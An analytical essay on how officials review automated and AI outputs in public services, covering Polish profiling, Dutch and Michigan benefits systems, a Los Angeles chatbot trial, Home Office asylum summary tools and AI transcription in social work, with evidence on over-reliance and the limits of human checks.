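Call workers in Allegheny County rejected about a third of mandatory flags, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. Counsellors in Polish job centres changed fewer than 1 percent of their software's outputs. Many of the counsellors were critical of the software, so trust in it probably doesn't explain the low rate. A more likely explanation is that they had about five minutes per case and had to justify any change in writing.

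### Five minutes per case

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could apply for. People with the second profile had the widest choice. About a third received the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes, and they had no right of appeal. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the software took eight of its 24 answers from existing records. A counsellor supplied the other 16 by asking open questions and ticking the closest options on a list that the unemployed person could not see. The software then calculated a profile, which the counsellor could accept or change.

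In 2014, each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. Interviews that December lasted 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds for each answer the counsellor had to supply. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took no more than four minutes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some questions and filled in what they thought they already knew.

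Because the same person entered the answers and reviewed the result, the lack of time made both less reliable. A counsellor might assume that someone who had turned down several jobs did not want to work, and enter that assumption into the software. The software would then return a profile that seemed to confirm it. A longer interview might have revealed that the jobs were too far from the only available nursery.

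### An explanation for every override

Counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58 percent of cases. They knew they could, since about half had done so at least once. But they had to type a justification for each change, which took time and could prompt an inspection by the ministry. The software also warned them that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* similarly explains that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

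A simple calculation shows how such rules can discourage overrides. Suppose that a counsellor whose mistake comes to light loses 60 minutes explaining it, and that justifying an override takes 6 minutes. Let q be the chance that the output is wrong, and s the share of wrongly accepted outputs that supervisors discover. Supervisors discover every mistaken override because the software logs it. Overriding then saves the counsellor time, on average, if

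q × s × 60 > 6 + (1 − q) × 60

If supervisors discover all wrongly accepted outputs, the counsellor should override when the chance of an error exceeds 55 percent. If they discover only one in five, the threshold rises to about 92 percent. Dropping the written justification would lower it only to 83 percent, so in this example the uneven scrutiny matters more than the paperwork. Real counsellors also care about the person in front of them, so they would be more willing to override than the formula suggests.

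Extra work also discouraged overrides in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues. Polish counsellors also risked having to defend an override. Using interviews, documents and statistics, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* that policy and organisational factors helped make even staff critical of the algorithm reluctant to overrule it. *How Context Matters*, which examines the same system, adds technological and professional factors. It argues that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limitations and neglected their working conditions.

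Some counsellors could influence the software's output beforehand, so they did not need to override it. One question was what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and the 22 possible answers did not include homelessness, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person got the third profile whatever the automated score.

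The low override rate therefore understates how much counsellors influenced the results. Their influence did not necessarily help the unemployed, who could neither see the ticked answers nor correct them. The ministry could at least examine a typed justification, but an answer chosen to suit the counsellor looked like ordinary data entry.

### Flagged files without reasons

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch benefits service used a risk model to select which applications for childcare and rent benefits officials should check. According to the service's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the model selected almost 93,000 applications. Officials made every decision on entitlement by hand, and they reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of the selected applications.

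According to Cofone's *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning*, the officials received no information about why the system had assigned a score. An official who knows that a file was selected because of an unusual number of childcare hours can ask the nursery about those hours. Without a reason, the official has to examine everything or look for any fault that might justify the selection.

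Withholding the model's reasons is not always a mistake. Employees of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions who check requests for advances also get no reasons, but they do not know that a model referred the case, so they have less cause to assume something is wrong. According to Cofone, the Dutch officials were reviewing claims that the system had flagged.

The missing reasons also hid discrimination. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. When the benefits service later examined a sample of the files, it found no information about nationality, so officials reading them could not have seen that nationality had affected the selection.

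Even if the officials had treated everyone they reviewed equally, this problem would have remained. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each make the same mistakes, but the model selects 200 people from one group and 50 from the other. If officials then reduce the benefits of 65 percent of the selected applicants in each group, 130 people in the first group lose money, compared with about 33 in the second. The officials never see the similar mistakes made by applicants the model did not select.

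### Pressure to recover money

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the Dutch tax authority, which ran the benefits service at the time, had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods. Amnesty argues that this gave the authority an incentive to recover as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were accurate. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authority to stop future payments and reclaim everything it had already paid.

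This target applied to the organisation, and individual officials may not have had quotas. Still, an official who spent an afternoon helping a parent find a missing document would have used staff time and reduced the amount recovered.

Pressure to work quickly also led the authority to skip some judgments. If parents it had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, it automatically added a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence, which made them ineligible to repay in instalments. Nobody verified the finding. According to Amnesty International, the only purpose of the threshold was to speed up decisions on thousands of requests for payment plans.

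The benefits service's study tested whether officials treated people more harshly when the model had selected their applications. Staff who had never handled the model's cases examined 1,200 of them and 1,200 from other checks. Two outside professors validated the design and results. Officials had phoned the applicant or a third party, such as a nursery, in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. Overall, the study found no indication that officials treated people more harshly when the model had selected them.

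However, officials were strict in both groups. In 221 of the 600 childcare cases selected by the model, the applicant did not answer a request for information or answered incompletely. Officials sent a reminder in 71 of these. In the comparison group, they sent 14 reminders in 197 such cases. When they sent no reminder, they reduced or stopped the benefit without further warning. The sample deliberately mixed cases with different outcomes, so these shares do not describe all 93,000 applications.

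These results make it less likely that special deference to the model explains the harshness, but the comparison has weaknesses. The other childcare cases involved people with large benefits, whom the service also considered risky, and the comparison group for rent benefits proved unsuitable. The staff also recorded only the steps officials took and did not judge whether the decisions were right, so the study cannot show how often officials accepted a wrong output.

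The model was also only one part of the childcare benefits scandal. Cofone puts the number of wrongly accused families at more than 26,000. About 5,500 of the people the model selected are officially recognized as victims, so most families probably came under suspicion in other ways.

### A rule that misled both staff and software

Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined its fraud decisions, which gives a better idea of how many errors its staff let through. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency used a computer program to identify fraud and assess penalties. The program decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of this review for people who had not appealed.

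| Who handled the case | Fraud findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The gap suggests that investigators prevented some wrong findings. But the cases the program referred may have differed from those it decided alone, so the gap does not measure the effect of a human check. Investigators also left in place almost 10,000 fraud findings that the agency later reversed.

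The agency explained that in most reversed cases, claimants had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Wage records can reveal an overpayment but provide little evidence of intent. To judge intent, an investigator usually has to ask the claimant what happened.

The widely quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The final error rate for cases without an investigator was 85 percent.

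The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains why so many findings failed even when staff were involved. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over an entire quarter. Suppose a woman earns $900 a week for six weeks, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. Averaging spreads her $5,400 over all 13 weeks, so she appears to have earned about $415 in each week she reported no wages.

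An investigator who followed the agency's method would have confirmed the program's mistake. Extra attention would have helped only if the investigator also questioned the method and asked the employer for weekly wages, which employers were often reluctant to provide. The US Department of Labor later prohibited the agency from using averages in this way.

Other errors were easier to prevent, and investigators might have avoided them with more time to contact people or wait for answers. In 15 percent of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. In another 7.5 percent, the information had arrived after the original decision, but nobody had reconsidered the case.

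Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averages, calculating benefit debts as if people had earned their annual income evenly over the year. This produced false debts for people whose earnings had varied. But the government had largely removed human checking, so Robodebt is mainly evidence of what happens without a reviewer, as are the Michigan cases that the program decided alone.

### What published agreement rates leave open

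Agencies and researchers have published figures on how often officials follow several of these systems, but the figures count different things.

| System | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | 99.4% | Profiles that counsellors left unchanged |
| Dane County bail recommendations | 75.5% | Decisions that matched a recommendation the judge had seen |
| Allegheny mandatory flags | 66% | Flagged referrals that workers screened in |
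| Dutch risk model | 60–70% | Selected applications in which officials reduced or stopped a benefit |

The Dutch model only selected applications and did not propose a decision, so the Dutch figure is not strictly an agreement rate. The high rate of reductions could mean the model was good at finding mistakes, or that officials could find a fault in almost any file if the rules were strict enough.

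Polish counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, which limits how many errors they could have corrected by overriding the software. If 5 percent of profiles were wrong, they corrected at most about 12 percent of the errors. If only 0.5 percent were wrong, they could have corrected them all. Neither calculation includes errors that counsellors avoided by adjusting the answers, and the number of wrong profiles they accepted can't be worked out from this rate alone.

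AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer's result was final in many offices, while in others the profile was only part of a broader assessment. A national average therefore cannot show which offices had let review become a formality.

### Efficiency targets and saved time

Automation could ease the pressure on reviewers if they were free to spend the time it saves on checking. The Home Office has a tool for prioritising immigration cases that recommends the next action to consider. In a dispute over a request for information, the department told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that it expected the tool to give staff more time for activities "such as caseworking".

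Whether officials have time to check a tool's outputs depends on their targets. Suppose an official handles 24 cases in an eight-hour day, at 20 minutes each, and a tool saves five minutes per case. If the target stays at 24, the official gains two hours a day for checking. If managers raise it to 32, the official gains no extra time and has eight more outputs to review.

Targets can also affect whom officials choose to help. Under the Polish reform, job centres with better results received extra money and could pay some of it to staff as bonuses. This encouraged staff to give programme places to people who already had good prospects. Counsellors therefore had little financial reason to move someone out of the third profile.

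*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments in which tools that gave people direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time than tools that helped them think a problem through. When a tool later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

Spatola argues that productivity targets and time pressure encourage the same habit, because questioning an output takes more effort than it seems to be worth. This is plausible and fits the Polish case, but the experiments he summarises concern the tool's design. To isolate the effect of targets, an agency would have to give similar groups of officials the same tool and different targets, then compare how many planted errors each group caught.

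His research also found that human expertise still influences people's decisions more than algorithmic expertise does. An official can therefore come to rely on a tool without believing that machines know best, perhaps because accepting its answers is the easiest way to finish the day's work.

### Losing the ability to decide unaided

Officials learn to recognize a sound decision partly by making decisions themselves. Allegheny County's call workers had done this before they received risk scores, and the experience may have helped them when the tool displayed wrong scores. A new worker who sees a score on every referral gets less practice at deciding without one.

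Spatola's research suggests that experienced staff can lose the ability too. He writes that as people adapt to highly automated tasks, they become less able to resist conforming and to detect errors. This loss of skill is harder to document in a public agency than a short interview or a compulsory justification, because it develops slowly and managers see only decisions made with the tool. Researchers could test for it by having officials decide cases unaided before they receive a tool and again after several years of using it. They would also need a similar group without the tool, since staff turnover or harder cases could produce the same decline.

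An agency may need these skills if a system fails. In August 2015, Michigan stopped letting its program decide fraud cases alone and gave those decisions to trained staff. It then needed people who could re-examine more than 60,000 old findings. If its staff had known only how to confirm results, they would probably have repeated many of the program's mistakes.

### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, even if that operator had little control over the failure. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation. A reviewer in a benefits office can be in this position, since the reviewer signs the decision but managers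 choose the software, set the caseload and write the rules.

Cummings's "moral buffer" makes people feel too little responsibility, while Elish worried that others would assign them too much. The same reviewer could give a decision little thought when signing it and take the blame when it turns out to be wrong.

In the Dutch and Michigan cases, at least some of the blame went above the reviewers. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority, and the government fell over the scandal. Michigan's governor appointed new leaders to the unemployment agency. These cases therefore give limited support to the claim that the reviewer ends up as the scapegoat. In Poland, fear of blame gave counsellors a reason to leave the profile unchanged even before any public failure.

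One could reply to Elish that formal responsibility can make reviewers more careful. The follow-up experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick supports this, because accountability reduced automation bias. If nobody were responsible for a decision, reviewers would have even less reason to open the file.

How much control the reviewer has largely explains the disagreement. The participants in that experiment were held accountable for getting the right answer, and they could find it on the instruments in front of them. A Polish counsellor had a few minutes to understand a person's circumstances and had to justify any departure from the software to supervisors. Making that counsellor more responsible for wrong profiles without allowing more time might only have increased the pressure to find a defensible answer. A Michigan investigator who felt fully responsible for every fraud finding could have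 asked the employer for weekly wage figures, but might never have received a reply.

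## What changes when the output is a written summary or answer?

A Michigan investigator who doubted a fraud finding had one claim to test, but an interview summary or a written answer to a question can contain many, with no sign of what the software left out. To check such an output fully, the reviewer has to read the document the tool was meant to save them from reading. Few researchers have studied how people in public services handle generated text. The best evidence so far comes from a trial with benefits advisers in Los Angeles and from British asylum casework and social work.

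### Omissions and confident prose

The transcript of an asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. A claimant might say on page 12 that the police detained her, and on page 38 that they came looking for her again after she had left the country. A summary that mentions the detention but not the later visit contains no false statement, but it omits the best evidence that she would be in danger if she returned. A decision-maker who suspects that a date in the summary is wrong can search the transcript for it, but they can't search for a fact they don't know is missing, so the only reliable way to find the omission is to read the whole transcript.

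Any summary has to leave out most of its source, so an omission is an error only if the missing fact matters. The software chooses what to leave out before the official has worked out which facts will decide the case. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) argues for this reason that a human signature on the final decision is not an adequate safeguard.

A written summary can also hide uncertainty. If the claimant said "maybe March, I'm not sure" and the summary gives the date as March, a reviewer who finds April elsewhere in the file may see a contradiction when the claimant was only unsure of the date. Caseworkers in Douglas County could tell middling risk scores from extreme ones, and ignored the middling ones, but a generated sentence about a doubtful point can look exactly like one about a point that is certain.

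The error rate is also harder to measure when a tool's output is written text. An agency can compare thousands of risk scores with what happened later, but specialists have to read each summary against its source and agree on which omissions count as errors.

### A trial with benefits advisers

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how chatbot answers affect caseworkers who help people apply for food benefits. The 125 caseworkers came from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles and had about four years' experience on average. They advise applicants on a dozen or more programmes, but eligibility workers in government agencies decide the claims. Wrong advice can still do harm, for example by persuading someone who qualifies not to apply.

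Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (food stamps). The questions covered mistakes that agencies often make, and two experts had confirmed each answer. One was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer was yes for a pensioner but no for a younger adult without a disability.

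The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The suggestions came from real language models, but the researchers had selected either the most helpful right answer or the most plausible wrong one in advance. This let them set the chatbot's accuracy at any of ten levels from 53 to 100 percent.

| Accuracy of the chatbot | Caseworkers | Their average accuracy |
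|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The best chatbots raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, and the worst group of chatbots raised it by 8. Individual wrong suggestions did damage that the averages don't show. For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a right and a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers got 38 percent of these questions right when they worked alone and 73 percent when they saw a right suggestion. When they saw a wrong one, they got about 20 percent right, 18 points lower than when they worked alone.

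Caseworkers corrected about 20 percent of wrong suggestions and rejected 27 percent of right ones. They probably rejected more than 20 percent of the wrong ones, since some caseworkers who rejected a wrong suggestion would have picked another wrong answer.

By the same figures, even a poor chatbot could help. A right suggestion raised accuracy by 35 points and a wrong one lowered it by 18, so a chatbot that was right only about a third of the time would have left accuracy on these questions unchanged overall. Most of the questions were hard, so caseworkers' accuracy had little room to fall.

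Caseworkers had much more accuracy to lose on easy questions, which at least 75 percent of unaided caseworkers answered correctly. A wrong chatbot suggestion reduced accuracy on these questions by about two-thirds, to roughly 25 percent. Even if a right suggestion had made everyone answer correctly, the chatbot would have needed to be right at least two-thirds of the time to avoid lowering overall accuracy on them. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of this effect is uncertain. It is still the study's clearest sign of over-reliance, because most of these caseworkers would have answered correctly without the wrong suggestion.

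### Too much trust and too little in the same people

Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots relied on them too little. They would have scored between 96 and 100 percent by accepting every suggestion, but averaged 76. On the hardest questions, those with a perfect chatbot were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for those without a chatbot. Caseworkers' accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's once the chatbot was right about 80 percent of the time, and improved little once it was right more than 90 percent of the time. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

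Both failures have the same cause if people can't tell good suggestions from bad ones. The correlation between caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy and its actual accuracy was 0.04, which is practically none. Caseworkers reported following about 70 percent of suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots, or between early and late questions.

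The worst chatbot gave 21 wrong answers out of 45. A caseworker who followed 70 percent of its suggestions, whatever their quality, would follow about 15 wrong ones and reject about 7 right ones. With a perfect chatbot, a caseworker with the same habit would reject 13 or 14 right suggestions. An observer might call the first result over-reliance and the second under-reliance, although the caseworker behaved the same way in both cases.

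Gosciak and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of trust, but more trust would not stop caseworkers from following wrong answers. Nava's benefits chatbot, which inspired the study, answered 85 percent of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. If caseworkers accepted 90 percent of its answers instead of 70 percent, then for every 1,000 questions they would follow 170 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones. That would help on average, but it would hurt clients whose caseworkers would otherwise have answered correctly. The chatbot's accuracy fell to 76 percent when the researchers turned the questions into open-ended ones like those caseworkers would actually ask.

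The study has other limits as a guide to review at work. The researchers asked caseworkers not to use outside tools such as Google, and the suggestions did not quote the policy they relied on. The trial therefore measured how well people judge an answer from their own knowledge rather than how well they check it. An official with the rules at hand might catch more errors, but would need more time than the caseworkers, who typically took 37 seconds per question with a chatbot and 38 without. Government eligibility workers also know the food-benefit rules better than these caseworkers, so they might resist more of the wrong suggestions or reject more of the right ones.

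More than a third of the participants failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the analysis because caseworkers also have competing demands at work. The results were similar when these participants were excluded.

Some advisers may stop using a tool that gives written answers. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which covers a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot of a benefits chatbot in Los Angeles, reports that use tended to fall over time unless the organisation kept encouraging it.

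### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, ran small pilots of two AI tools with officials who decide asylum claims (*Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, 2025). One tool summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview. The other answers questions about conditions in the claimant's country by searching and summarising the department's policy notes.

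| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Decision-makers with summaries reviewed transcripts 32 percent faster, which implies that they took about 49 minutes and the comparison group about 72. The policy tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when officials wrote the decision. Staff recorded these times themselves, and the department had picked available units rather than representative ones.

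Specialists read every summary before a decision-maker saw it. They removed 9 percent because of inaccurate or missing information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. Only 26 users answered a survey, and 23 percent of them, about six people, were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. Most (77 percent) said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it contained the right amount of information.

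The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users said they saved little time because of this. Users of the policy tool could follow references more easily. They reported that it gave enough information and references for 82 percent of queries.

### How much checking cancels the saving

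A decision-maker who spends more than 23 minutes checking a summary loses time by using it. At the comparison group's pace, 23 minutes is enough to read 16 pages of a 50-page transcript. If a summary omitted an important fact that was equally likely to be on any page, those 16 pages would contain it about a third of the time.

Checking only the statements in the summary is faster, but it can still take up all the time the summary saved. Without references, a reviewer might need two minutes to find each statement in the transcript, so checking 12 statements would take 24 minutes, which is more than the 23 minutes saved. If references led straight to the right page and each check took 30 seconds, checking all 12 would take 6 minutes and leave 17 minutes saved. This check would still not reveal anything the summary had left out.

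The 23-minute saving also excludes the time specialists spent checking summaries in the pilot. Decision-makers used 91 of every 100 summaries the tool produced, which saved about 2,090 minutes. If a specialist needed more than 21 minutes to check each of the 100, the pilot used more staff time than it saved.

Whether a 23-minute check is worthwhile also depends on the harm it prevents. Suppose that 9 percent of summaries are faulty, that one faulty summary in ten would lead to a wrong decision, and that a check catches 60 percent of the faults. Checking then prevents about one wrong decision in every 185 cases. This takes roughly 71 hours of staff time, which is little compared with the harm of sending someone back to persecution.

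Officials are supposed to read the whole transcript even when they have a summary, so the reported time saving is hard to interpret. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. But the summary could also help officials read the transcript faster without skipping anything, because they would already know the outline of the story. Some users described it as a refresher that gave them their bearings. The pilot did not record which pages people read, so it cannot show how much of the saving came from faster reading and how much from reading less.

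### Why the pilots could not rule out over-reliance

The evaluation concluded that the summaries did not affect decision quality and that users did not feel influenced by them. But the pilot was poorly suited to detecting over-reliance, because specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty. Decision-makers saw few wrong summaries, so the pilot did not show how often they would catch errors.

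None of the 11 people interviewed about the summary tool thought it had influenced their decisions or could do so. But people cannot report an influence they did not notice, and someone who never learned of a missing fact has no reason to think its absence mattered. Interviewees also reasoned that the summary could not influence them because it did not replace any stage of the process. This reasoning relies on how the department meant the tool to be used rather than on how tired people with a queue of cases use it.

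The Home Office also assessed a sample of decisions from each group and found that similar proportions passed, but it did not publish the sample sizes. Even checking every case in the pilot could have missed an effect large enough to matter, because so many asylum decisions fall short for other reasons. The target is for at least 75 percent of decisions to reach an acceptable quality score, and the main decision-making units had missed it for over two years, according to *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the UK's borders inspector.

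If 30 percent of decisions failed without summaries and 33 percent failed with them, the department would need to assess about 3,800 decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The pilot covered 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Campaigners estimate that the department processes about 70,000 cases in four months. A 3-point increase in the failure rate across those cases would mean about 2,100 more faulty decisions.

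The assessors linked no failed decision to the tool, but such a link would be hard to see. An assessor who noticed that a decision ignored the police's second visit would probably record a failure to consider evidence. Unless the assessor also had the summary, they would have no reason to attribute the failure to it.

The department could have run a better test with the summaries that specialists had identified as faulty. In a trial on closed cases, it could have given decision-makers these summaries along with the transcripts and counted how many faults they noticed. A second group, given only the transcripts, would have shown how often people miss the same facts without a summary, as they surely sometimes do in 50 pages.

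### From pilot to routine use

The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that all asylum decision-makers received the policy tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026, and that both tools rely on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, investigated the tools for six months using ministers' answers and freedom of information requests.

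Shortly before the summaries became routine, a member of Parliament asked about the tools' error rates. The responsible minister replied with the pilot's two figures: specialists had removed 9 percent of the summaries, and 23 percent of users were not fully confident (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). The second figure measures users' confidence, and in the Los Angeles trial people's impressions of a chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy.

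When asked how the department would keep faulty summaries from caseworkers, Norris said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document submitted. He said staff had a dedicated inbox for reporting errors in the policy tool, and that a similar arrangement would follow for summaries. The department also logs every question staff put to the policy tool, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

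Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers do not have to check the outputs against the original material. This can be true even when an official reads the whole transcript, since they may never compare it with the summary. An official who reads the summary first may also pay less attention to passages that it made seem unimportant.

The department's specialists now check a sample of summaries instead of all of them. Between April and July 2026 they examined 203, and 45 (22 percent) failed the first assessment. Of 56 that went to a second assessment, 30 failed again. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the campaigners' point that even the summaries that failed twice made up 15 percent of the sample, well above the pilot's 9 percent.

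The two rates may not measure the same thing. The pilot's specialists rejected summaries for inaccurate or missing information. On the later form, as Illingworth describes it, omission of the most important facts is one of five criteria, but a low score on it cannot make a summary fail. A summary fails only if it is not useful for orientation in the case or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. A severe omission might make a summary useless for orientation, but a summary that reads well and lacks a crucial fact could pass. The 22 percent may therefore understate omissions, the problem that is hardest for a decision-maker to see.

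The Open Rights Group also criticises the small sample, which it puts at 0.3 percent of the estimated 70,000 cases. If the department chose the 203 summaries at random, they would be enough to estimate the error rate roughly, and the true share failing the first assessment would probably lie between 17 and 28 percent. But checking so few summaries does almost nothing to protect claimants. If every case had a summary and 15 percent were unfit for use, about 10,000 unfit summaries would have reached decision-makers in those four months.

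Caseworkers sent seven reports to the feedback inbox in the same period. Illingworth points out that voluntary channels always miss problems, so seven is a poor estimate of the number of bad summaries. The figure does suggest that the department cannot count on caseworkers to report bad summaries. Caseworkers may not have noticed the faults, or they may have corrected them without reporting them.

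Claimants can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary, where they might spot an omission at once. The department does not specifically tell them that it used AI. A legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group concluded that the tools are probably unlawful.

Safeguards for the policy tool have weakened. In April, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had ended.

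It is also unclear whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 had fallen by about 42 percent compared with the same period in 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 percent. These figures do not show that summaries slowed officials down, because staffing or policy may also have changed. But nobody can cite national output as proof that the 23-minute saving continued outside the pilot.

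Any time the tools save may not go into checking. Tuckett found that managers had set productivity targets with little or no equivalent emphasis on quality, and that new staff had received compressed training. These findings describe the office before the summary tool's rollout, which came after the inspection ended.

An independent inspection of the tools may follow. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the borders inspector had asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for the next year, though the inspectorate would not confirm that it was considering the tools. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make all decisions, that staff cannot use the tools in isolation, and that it would publish updated evaluations.

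### Transcription in social work

Social workers often have evidence that an asylum decision-maker with an old transcript lacks, because they attended the conversation. Many now record visits with AI tools that transcribe what people said and can draft a summary. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 British local authorities used one such tool in 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the research body where Parker works, published a study of these tools in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025 (CASCAIDr, 2026).

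*Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic about the tools, and many said the tools left them more time for the people in their care. The researchers also found wide differences in how accurate people thought the tools were and who they thought was responsible for oversight. Some social workers spent a few minutes checking a transcript or summary, while others spent hours. This range makes an average time saving almost meaningless, since someone who saves an hour of typing may then spend two hours checking.

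The interviewees had caught some serious errors, including gibberish in place of names and false reports that someone had thought about suicide. Someone who was in the room can therefore recognise a glaring invention, but the interviews can't show how many errors people missed, because interviewees could describe only the ones they had noticed. Parker suggests that a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries would be harder to spot than a plain mistake. A social worker might find nothing wrong with any one summary that dwelt on a mother's feelings and a father's job, and the pattern would appear only across hundreds of files.

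Parker also says that, despite their errors, the tools' outputs may be as good as an overstretched social worker's notes, or better. Handwritten notes also leave things out. The same argument applies equally to asylum summaries. Councils cannot yet tell whether the outputs are as good, because they have no detailed comparisons of the tools' accuracy or bias, and according to Eichler existing evaluations prioritise efficiency over the effects on people.

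So far, social workers have mostly decided for themselves how to use the time they save. One team leader expected this could change if services responded with bigger caseloads or shorter appointments. Parker therefore wants authorities to protect some of the saved time for review, especially because social workers bear full responsibility for what the tools produce.

Only someone who was at the visit can check the record against their own memory, and only while that memory is fresh. A social worker who reviews the record of Monday's visit on Friday, after a dozen other visits, may no longer be sure what the family said. A colleague who takes over the case a year later, or a court that reads the file, has only the text. To them, a false report of suicidal thoughts would look like any other entry, though the social worker at the visit could have recognised the error at once.

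## Which changes to the screen reduce over-reliance?

Most reviewers, unlike a social worker who attended the visit, cannot recognise a false entry from memory. The errors they catch therefore depend largely on what the screen shows and how quickly they can reach the evidence from it. A change to the screen is worth making if the errors it helps reviewers catch outweigh the correct outputs it makes them reject and the time it takes.

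Researchers have tested changes to the screen mainly on online workers, students and volunteers. There is little evidence from officials. In Selten and colleagues' experiment with police officers, a short explanation made no significant difference to trust.

### Explanations

An explanation gives the reviewer reasons for an output, as a list of the factors that counted most or as a paragraph. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. This casts doubt on the theory that a reviewer who sees bad reasons will reject the answer.

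Later experiments mostly had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online participants to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation written by a language model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation, but no style made them more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy did not improve because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

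In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations. They had 228 evaluators screen 48 entries. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Both groups with AI made better choices than the group without it. The rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but did not further improve their choices.

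The rationales had their strongest effect when the AI recommended rejection. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the paper, in which rationales led evaluators to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. The rationales also reduced "productive overrides", in which an evaluator correctly departs from a flawed recommendation. The panel could only give an expert opinion on which ideas were promising, so it is less certain that a rejection was wrong here than in a benefit claim with a known income. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), found that rationales raised adherence by 12 percentage points on subjective criteria and made no difference on objective ones, perhaps because people can more easily resist a persuasive rationale when they can check it against a fact.

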